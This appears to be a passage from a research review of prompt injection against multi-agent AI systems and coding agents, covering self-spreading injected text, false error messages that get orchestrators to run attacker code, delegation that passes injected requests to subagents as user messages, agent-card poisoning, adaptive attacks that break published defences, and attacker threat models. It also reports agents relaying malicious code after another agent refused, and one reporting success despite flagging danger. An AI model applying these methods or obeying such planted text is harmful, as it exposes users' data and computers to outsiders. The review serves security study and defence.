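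*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) summarizes the self-copying attacks as succeeding over 80% of the time with GPT-4o. Success was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the history, because one agent that failed to copy the text broke the chain. If each handover works with probability p, the text survives n handovers with probability pⁿ, which is only 77% for five handovers at 95% each. With partial history, a comparison attack that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. When agents shared the full history, however, the comparison attack was better at data theft in the longer chains, perhaps because the self-copying attack also required each agent to copy the text correctly.

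GPT-3.5 was harder to attack than GPT-4o because it was less competent. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it had usually ignored the planted text (66% of failures). GPT-3.5 ignored the text in only 9% of failures and more often did nothing, made an error or garbled the text when copying it. The "security by incompetence" described in WASP had the same cause.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns where agents talked in random pairs and one agent was infected at the start. The infecting text reached all 10 agents in a small town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in a larger one by about turn 10.7. It spread this well only because it included an instruction for the agents' memory system to rate it as highly important. Without that instruction, the infection died out after about three turns.

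The attacker's access in the first experiment is realistic, since EchoLeak's attacker also needed only to get an email read. To steal data, the attacker also has to know or guess which roles the agents play. The town is a weaker basis for a threat model because the researchers infected the first agent by overwriting its standing instructions, which an outsider normally can't do.

### Code that the agents would refuse to run

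Triedman and colleagues assumed that every agent was honest and that the attacker controlled only a web page or a file. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. The user asked for the contents of the page or file, which included text made to look like an error message. The agent that read it passed the false error on to the orchestrator, which tried to fix it by having another agent run the attacker's code. That code would have given the attacker control of the computer.

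Triedman and colleagues call the reading agent a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The orchestrator would have had reason to distrust a web page, but it received a status report from another agent.

The table compares attacks through a web page with runs where the user openly asked for malicious code. The ranges span results across frameworks and orchestrators.

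| Model | User asks directly | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58% to 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43% to 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2% to 60% |

The paper's success rates for the five set-ups, averaged over models, range from 45% to 64%, but simple averages of its per-model figures range from 49% to 77%. MetaGPT ran the code in 45% of the web attacks but only 3% of those that used a local file.

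A refusal by one agent did not reliably protect the user. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that browsed files then wrote some as an example of what not to run, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, a coding agent noted that the code was dangerous but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead.

The attacker controls a page that someone asks an agent to read, which is as realistic as the access Greshake and colleagues assumed. The attack fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues present it as different, partly because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Those failures show that the templates were poor at this task, but they are weaker evidence about injection in general. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the frameworks ran the code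 without anyone's approval.

### Altering messages on the way

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts everything sent to one agent. The attacker uses a language model to read these messages, write new instructions for that agent and revise them in response to how the conversation develops. The attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

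The agents answered science questions or wrote short programs. The attacker wanted them to refuse all work or to produce a specific output, such as a wrong answer or a program with an extra function that scanned the user's files. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in all 64 combinations of goal, task, framework and arrangement of agents, and more than 70% of the time in 50 of them.

Extra code was easy to insert because it didn't stop the program from working. Getting the agents to give wrong answers was harder, especially when other agents could discuss them. In AutoGen, the attacker got the intended wrong answer to biology questions 93.1% of the time when three agents worked in a line, but only 43.9% when all three could talk to each other. In the second setup, intercepting the last speaker's messages instead of the second speaker's raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%.

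He, Lin and colleagues then attacked two systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT, whose agents work in sequence, produced the attacker's code in at least 75.7% of cases, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, because the system fixed what each phase had to produce. The attack worked 45% to 69% of the time through the two agents involved in coding.

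The study's weak point is its assumption about the attacker's access. The stated justification is that agents on different servers may communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. But the attacker must replace messages as well as read them, and ordinary encryption prevents both. MetaGPT and ChatDev also normally pass messages inside one program, so nobody on a network could intercept them.

The results for agents in a line are still informative about a more likely attacker, one who takes over an agent with planted text. An agent in the middle of a line receives messages only from the one before it, so an attacker who takes over that earlier agent has much the same control over the next one without touching the network, though probably with less chance to revise the attack.

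### How delegation raises the standing of a stranger's text

Model developers have a defence that should help here. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results come last:

system > user > model output > tool result.

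When two instructions conflict, the model should act as if it had never seen the lower-priority one, or refuse if it can't proceed. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to ignore every instruction in a web page. Developers still use this approach. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of such conflicts from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Neither ranking has a level for messages from another agent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five levels and noted that no published method had gone beyond three or four. When an orchestrator gives work to a subagent, the software therefore has to give the message one of the existing labels, commonly "user".

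He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, showed what follows from that choice. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project downloaded from the internet:

1. The main agent opens a file in the project. The text arrives as a tool result, the lowest level, and encourages the agent to delegate a set-up step.
2. The main agent passes the step to a subagent. The software delivers it as a user message.
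3. The subagent treats the step as its user's request and runs a program that lets outsiders control the computer.

When the researchers tested this case on OpenAI's Codex, the main agent received the request as a tool result. It refused to start the program after inspecting the code and recognising the danger. The subagent, which ran on the same model, started the program. The model followed its ranking both times, but the request to the subagent had the wrong label.

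The researchers tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six current coding agents. They first used three earlier injection methods that left the text at the lowest level, with ten tries each, and then made up to ten tries through delegation.

| Product | Goals reached by earlier methods | Goals reached through delegation | Success per try, through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
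| Claude Code | 0 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Kimi | 0 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |
| Qwen Code | 1 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 | 13 | 61.7% |

On Claude Code, the attack failed only when the subagent had not received the step. Three of the products can also have a second model review risky actions. The attack still reached all 13 goals with this review in place, because the reviewer relied on the same labels to judge what the user had approved. Scheduled tasks and long-running goals caused the same problem on the products tested, because the software stores the agent's text and later returns it as a user message.

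This attacker can write files in a project and knows how the product assembles its messages, which is public for the five open-source products. The access is realistic because people download strangers' code. Someone who set the project up by hand might have run the same program, but the direct attacks show that the agents would usually have protected them. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because a subagent also starts without the main agent's record of where the request came from, and a short command looks less suspicious than an injected paragraph.

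Labeling each message with its origin helps only if the model acts on the label. Lee and Tiwari tried putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. This alone cut the success rate of their attack by only 5%. Combined with a symbol that marked other agents' text, it stopped every attack they tried, all of them written by hand.

### Deployed products and other people's agents

There is little evidence from multi-agent products in use. Most of it comes from security companies' demonstrations, which rarely include success rates. Research has concentrated on other channels or on single agents, according to surveys by Shahriar and colleagues and by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, 2026).

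The clearest case, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in November, involves Now Assist, the assistant in ServiceNow's business software. AppOmni, a security company, created an account that could file support tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. Now Assist's agents ran with the administrator's permissions, and agents in the same channel could find and call on each other by default.

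Any junior employee might have this attacker's access, which makes the case more realistic than one where the attacker intercepts messages. However, the attack depends on tools that act without a person's approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates for 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system built to resemble a commercial one. Four defences cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The tests still used a system built by researchers rather than a product with customers.

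When agents have different owners, the attacker can own one of them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange work. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported a demonstration by Unit 42 in which a malicious agent slipped instructions into an ongoing A2A conversation. Unlike a planted document, such an agent can answer questions and build trust over several exchanges. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself and blamed agents' default trust in their collaborators.

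An agent may not need to start a conversation to attack another. Under A2A, each agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) showed that a host agent can treat instructions in the card as commands, much as agents do with MCP tool descriptions. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, described the same weakness. The nearest case among consumer products is the hijacked ChatGPT Atlas that got Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order.

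The largest public meeting place for agents is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. Its agents read and answer each other's posts while people mostly watch, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted over two million registered agents. Moltbook resembles a far larger version of Lee and Tiwari's town, but the infection in that town spread through sustained conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the site's activity may lack sustained exchange, so the town's rate of spread is a poor guide to how fast an infection would spread on Moltbook.

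## Attackers who adapt, retry and use AI

The attackers described so far mostly wrote their text once. Researchers put it in an email, a tool description or a message between agents and recorded whether it worked. A static attacker like this chooses the attack in advance and doesn't adjust it to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response.

### Why a fixed list can mislead

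Prompt sandwiching is a simple defence in which the developer repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on its task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested it on AgentDojo, where the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They then searched for better wording, which raised the success rate above 95%. A typical successful message presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop such an attack, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

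Designers often build a defence from published attacks and test it on similar ones, but an attacker can keep the same goal while changing whatever the defence detects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detectors trained on text that sounds like a command. These detectors can miss the same request when it reads like a remark about what a team has agreed.

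Testing against a fixed list of attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to behave as if the planted text were absent. One trains the model's answers and the other its internal activity. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, training the answers worked better against fixed attacks. On one benchmark, for example, 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.6% for training the internal activity. Against an attacker trained on the defended model, training the answers did worse, with an attack success rate of 57.4%, compared with 37.0% for training the internal activity.

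### Eight defences, then twelve

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 3. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, rewording of outside text and extra training. The researchers tailored an attack to each defence, mostly using versions of Zou and colleagues' search for adversarial suffixes.

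The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. The original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but at most 10% of the adaptive ones.

This attacker had the weights of the agent's model and full access to the defence. A stranger who plants text in a product review would have the same access only if the developer used public models and a known defence. The search also takes many queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, Zou and colleagues' version uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512) to produce one short suffix. That is feasible on the attacker's own copy of a model but hardly on someone else's service.

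Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences and relied less on the weights, using a gradient search on only one defence. For the others, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write better attacks, or an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

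| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
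| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge of it added 19 percentage points. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have given little protection.

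The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges. Together, the entrants beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the same problems. But the entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and they got feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. Their result also combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do.

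Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their success rates therefore don't show how much harder each defence makes an attack. The researchers accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They took the most successful attack against each defence and averaged the success rates. On a small Qwen model, the average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, selected because they were vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

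### Nine ways to protect a secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long defences last against an attacker who keeps trying. The study comes mainly from Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the chatbot and a user trying to extract three secrets, such as a login token, from the chatbot's system prompt. As the attacker, it wrote ten messages per round, read the replies and revised the best attempts.

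The study covered nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. The table shows when the attacker first got a reply that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which normally means all three secrets leaked together.

| Defence | Round of the breakthrough | Messages sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90 |
| Screening the user's messages | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
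| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| All of the above | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |
| All of the above with the output filter | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Because it only compares strings, an attacker can't get around it just by getting the model to ignore a rule. The two set-ups with the filter leaked nothing in three runs each. The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks for these six runs, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

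Deep and colleagues conclude that only output filtering held, but their scores suggest that the combined defences without the filter also kept the secrets from leaking, at least word for word. Each leaked secret adds 0.3 to a reply's score, and no reply scored above 0.1 under those defences. Fragments of the prompt did appear in 23 of 5,000 replies.

The filter's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program both look for secrets in their original form. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could get past both. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a second check for meaning.

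The test covers only secrets in a system prompt. A developer can list those secrets in advance and have a program search for them, or keep them out of the prompt. No such list exists for most harmful actions by an agent. An inflated refund, for example, contains no forbidden string.

Deep and colleagues also tested the chatbot, without a defence, on three models with their normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Each model played both attacker and chatbot, so Claude's slower result could mean it was better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them.

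### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once in 100.

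Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Its estimate is too low when the attacker learns from failures. In Deep and colleagues' test, the defences that broke leaked almost nothing for many rounds and then leaked the secrets in a single round. Security rules at the start and end of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Anyone who estimated p from the first 25 rounds would have expected the secrets to stay safe.

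The formula gives too high a figure when some cases are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed once in 100 tries on every case, or that they always succeed on one case in 100 and never on the rest. In the second situation, retrying gains the attacker nothing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) found large differences between scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time across 21 scenarios but 60% of the time in one of them. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often overall, at 11.1%, but only 7% of the time in that same scenario.

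Jain and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first try and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. The attacking model could read the earlier replies, but retrying alone could explain much of the rise, since 15 independent tries at 1% each would have a 14% chance of at least one success.

### Google DeepMind's figures by number of tries

A single success rate doesn't show how many tries the attacker had. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) therefore reports how many scenarios a model withstands after a given number of attempts. The team built 100 scenarios in which an outsider controls part of one tool result and wants the agent to make an unrelated tool call. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 20 tries each, or 320 in all. The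 table gives the results when Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | After 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The retry formula fits the Gemini 3.8 Flash row almost exactly. If every try had the same chance of success, a model that resisted 34% of scenarios after 150 tries would resist 10% after 320, as Flash did. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same calculation predicts 74%, but the model resisted only 66%. Later tries against Argon succeeded more often than earlier ones, as one would expect if the attacking agents were learning.

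These figures don't directly measure harm. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model obeys planted text at all, since a model might reject a dangerous request only because it recognises the danger. They also switched off the defences Google puts around its models.

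They left those defences on in a separate test on 80 AgentDojo cases. Agents running on the open model GLM-5.3 got past them in six cases within 25 tries, while an earlier public attack tool succeeded in two. The target was Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table, so the test doesn't show how well the same defences would protect Argon.

### What AI saves the attacker

In Kurakin and colleagues' study, people set the goal and wrote the program that scored each attempt, but the attacking agents wrote the persuasive messages. The attack's strength therefore depended on the model the agents ran on. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when the agents ran on any of three Flash models, but 87% of scenarios when they ran on Argon.

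An outsider would have trouble copying the strongest version of the attack. The researchers used Gemini without its safety classifiers, which the public can't switch off, and they note that most teams keep such attack tools private to prevent misuse. Open models are easier to get, but they succeeded against Argon in only about 3% of scenarios or fewer within 150 tries. Outsiders will find the attack easier to copy as open models improve.

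Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, had AI agents do more of the researcher's job. The agents proposed explanations for why a target might fail, tested them, and kept those that held up repeatedly. They then used these explanations to write a single attack for each new case, with no feedback or second try. The targets were Claude Code and Codex, running on three open-weight models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own.

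The attacks succeeded in 47.0% of the new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The paper also reports how well the benchmarks' published attacks worked without changes. The table gives the averages for the three models, first in Claude Code and then in Codex.

| Benchmark | Attacker | AI-written attacks | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | The user | 77.4%, 74.8% | 65.2%, 54.8% |
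| AgentDyn | An outsider | 25.0%, 20.2% | 10.7%, 5.4% |
| DTap | Either | 47.6%, 36.7% | 48.6%, 37.1% |

The published attacks averaged 37.0%, better than any of the five rival methods, so the AI researcher's real advantage over copying them was 10 points. It had no advantage on DTap and the clearest one on AgentDyn, where it more than doubled the success rate of an outsider planting text.

The preparation was modest. The AI researcher made 594 attempts on Claude Code and 634 on Codex, or about 70 for each combination of benchmark and model. Mao and colleagues stopped each attempt after ten minutes, so the Claude Code attempts took at most 99 hours of the target's time. Neither team gives a price for its attacks, and these counts exclude the attacking models' work, so the cost is unclear.

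Defenders can use the same search. Mao and colleagues wrote fixes for the weaknesses the AI researcher had identified, which cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 points. But they tested the fixes on attacks written beforehand, so an attacker who knew about the fixes might do better.

### When a search finds nothing

Some recent papers still test only against static attackers and acknowledge this limit. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond to a tool result containing planted text as it would to the clean version. With Google's Gemma model, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only one percentage point. They claim robustness only against attacks chosen without reference to the defended model.

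Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, using another team's published tool. The tool improves its attacks by comparing better attempts with worse ones, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, so it had no differences to work with. They left the runs out of their results and wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Kurakin and colleagues' attackers avoided this problem because their scoring program gave partial credit. An attempt that got the agent to call the right tool with the wrong details scored higher than one the agent ignored. Without partial credit, a success rate of zero can mean either that the defence is strong or that the search had no signal showing which attempts came closer.

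Some defences have survived adaptive attacks in tests run by their designers. He, Wang and colleagues used a wide variety of AI-written attacks to train models to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on 40 cases, as in the team's comparison of earlier defences, those averages correspond to seven and nine successes out of 240. The result is encouraging, but the team chose the attacks itself, as had the designers whose defences Athalye and colleagues broke.

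Static tests are easy to run and other teams can repeat them exactly, but they go out of date quickly. Even an adaptive attack becomes static once others replay it. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Yet their own agents got Gemini 4 Argon to follow planted instructions in a third of scenarios.

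### How many tries does an outsider get?

The attackers in these studies had far more chances, and usually saw far more, than a stranger who sends an email.

| Attacker | Tries | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants in Nasr and colleagues' contest | Repeated | The agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the result |
| Deep and colleagues' AI user | Up to 5,000 per run | Every reply |
| Jain and colleagues' AI attacker | 15 rounds per run | Earlier replies |
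| Kurakin and colleagues' agents | 320 per scenario | What the target did, with partial credit for near misses |
| Mao and colleagues' AI researcher | About 70 in preparation, then one per case | The target's steps during preparation, nothing afterwards |
| A stranger who emails someone with an assistant | One per email | Often nothing |

The number of tries matters most for a user attacking a chatbot. Deep and colleagues' attacker sent 2,770 messages before breaking the strongest single prompt-based defence, and nobody closed the account. An operator who noticed hundreds of messages asking about the system prompt could have ended the attack much earlier. Jain and colleagues likewise treated each message as a new conversation, so the model could not detect repeated attempts.

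Feedback helps attackers only modestly. When Kurakin and colleagues let agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the target model's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which the target resisted 150 tries fell from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 70% to 68% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Hiding a model's reasoning is worthwhile, but it doesn't make up for a weak model.

An outsider can also send one message to many people. If 10,000 assistants read an email that works 1% of the time, the attacker can expect about 100 successes without seeing any replies. But many of those assistants may run on the same model with the same defences, so the email might work on thousands of them or on none. A vendor that spots the email can also block every copy.

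The stranger's best option is to rehearse the attack, as Zenity Labs did on Comet. Rehearsing on a different model hides failed attempts from the product's vendor and may work nearly as well. When Mao and colleagues attacked one open model on AgentHazard with explanations learned from another, their success rate was 88% of what they got with explanations learned from the target itself.

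## What papers assume in 2026 and what attackers have been seen doing

Papers on agents fairly often assume that the attacker is a stranger who emails someone's assistant and never sees a reply, but this is not the most common assumption. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agents and security, 86 of them about threats to agents. Of these, 77 state what access the attacker has to the model. The table shows numbers of papers, converted from the survey's percentages.

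| Access to the model | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | 40 | 51.9% |
| None | 21 | 27.3% |
| Weights or gradients (white-box) | 12 | 15.6% |
| Partial knowledge (grey-box) | 4 | 5.2% |

The stranger who sends an email is one of the attackers with no access. Few papers assume the attacker has much beyond access to the model. Of the 86 papers, 18 (20.9%) require access to training or gradients, five (5.8%) require the ability to run tools, three (3.5%) require a channel between agents, and two (2.3%) require the ability to write directly to memory. Most attacks on memory use ordinary questions instead, as MINJA did.

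Shahriar and colleagues remark that the assumed access "tracks the attack surface, not the attacker's resources". Researchers assume whatever access their chosen target requires, whether or not a likely attacker would have it. Those who study backdoors, for example, assume access to training because that is when an attacker installs a backdoor, and those who study messages between agents assume access to the messages.

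*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, reports a similar pattern in research on language models sold as cloud services. Work on jailbreaks assumes a hostile user and an honest provider, while work on prompt injection assumes an honest user and a hostile outsider. Work on encrypted computation assumes a provider who might read customers' data, and work on model theft treats the provider as the victim. A real attacker can take on several of these roles, for instance by testing an attack as a customer and then planting it as an outsider.

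The survey's percentages therefore reflect research topics more than attackers. They also reflect convenience, since black-box attacks need no weights, training or special equipment. Shahriar and colleagues still take the success of so many black-box attacks as evidence that outsiders can compromise agents without special privileges. It is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but the count can't show how often an attempt would work, because researchers are less likely to publish attacks that failed. The papers mostly omit the attacker's resources, and only 14 report the tokens or time an attack used.

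### What the attacker knows

Papers that share a label such as "black-box" can describe very different attackers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes the attacker knows the agent's whole design, including its prompt templates and tools. It separately varies whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only query the model, and whether the attacker knows the user's exact task or only the type of work.

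Researchers can use this grid to measure how much each advantage helps an attacker. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, knowing the exact task helped little, because text written to work across many tasks did at least as well as text tailored to one. Against a small Qwen model, a gradient search, which uses the model's weights, succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a language model that kept rewriting the text after seeing the results. This shows a weakness in the gradient search, not that weights are useless, because an attacker who has the weights could run both searches.

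Access to the target mattered more. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, although the adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on open models in 2023 had worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The grid's black-box attacker still gets far more information than most outsiders would. After each attempt, the attacking model received the agent's full reply and tool calls, along with a score. The threat model also sets no limit on the attacker's money or number of attempts.

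*AttriGuard* tests its defence against an all-knowing "adaptive" attacker and a "realistic" one. The realistic attacker knows nothing about the agent, the defence or the user's task and sees no results, so their text has to work almost anywhere. Fixed attacks never beat the paper's defence. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 beat it 6.6% of the time, while other defences failed 29.5% to 82.0% of the time under the same kind of test. Reporting both results lets readers see how much a defence relies on the attacker's ignorance.

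Many plausible attackers fall between these two. Someone who copied Zenity's work on Comet would know the product and could rehearse on their own accounts, but would not see the victim's session. *AttriGuard* also excludes attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as one that biases its review of a research paper. Most of the injections that researchers have found on public websites are of this kind.

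Some recent papers still assume a static attacker. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does so in testing programs that screen text for prompt injection. The assumption suits one of the paper's main questions, how often detectors block harmless text, because harmless text doesn't adapt to the detector. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on an ordinary test but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. The benchmark's detection rates are less reliable, because a persistent attacker would probably evade detectors more often than its fixed attacks do.

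### Where the attacker can write

Narisetty and colleagues define the attacker by the channels they control, using the trust labels applied earlier to the email assistant. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the defence and can adapt to it, but can't change the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. A developer can apply this definition to almost any agent by listing its channels.

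The definition depends on correct labels. A user might paste in hostile text, and Narisetty and colleagues note that one deployed system treats content as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An attacker who benefits from such a mistake doesn't need any of the powers in the threat model.

Narisetty and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker than the one they define. They tested Progent, the defence that checks tool calls against a policy, with an agent running on a small Qwen model. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. But that attack was a single handwritten template, while the attacker they define can search for better wording. They say that a stronger search remains to be tried.

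The definition also doesn't limit the number of attempts, which can greatly affect the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues themselves cite figures showing that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

For research agents, Luo and colleagues divide attackers more finely:

| Level | What the attacker can do |
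|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker, and the agent makes its own mistakes, such as inventing a reference |
| C1 | Publish web pages |
| C2 | Edit other people's pages, such as forum threads |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results, for example through advertisements |
| C4 | Send requests to the agent as its user |
| C5 | Watch the agent's searches or network traffic |

Luo and colleagues rank the levels from weakest to strongest, but an attacker at C5 can't change anything the agent reads, while one at C1 can. The levels are better understood as positions, and one person can hold several. The scale doesn't include the attacker's knowledge, which Luo and colleagues say papers should also report because success rates can't be compared without it.

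An additional level, C6, covers an attacker who controls the search service, the tools or the other agents that a research agent relies on. None of the 34 studies reviewed considered this attacker.

### An attacker who decides when the model obeys

The success rate of a prompt injection attack depends on how persuasive the attacker's text is and how many times the attacker tries. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* removes both dependencies by assuming the attacker can choose which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. The paper also specifies what the attacker can observe and what an obeyed instruction can do, from making one tool call to running a whole program.

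If the model may obey anything, a defence can only limit the consequences. The paper therefore compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if

leaks of the agent ⊆ leaks of the copy,

which means that an injection reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have learned from the copy. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar causes no new leak, since an ordinary request would have had the same effect. An instruction to include a password reset code does cause one, because the copy would never send the code.

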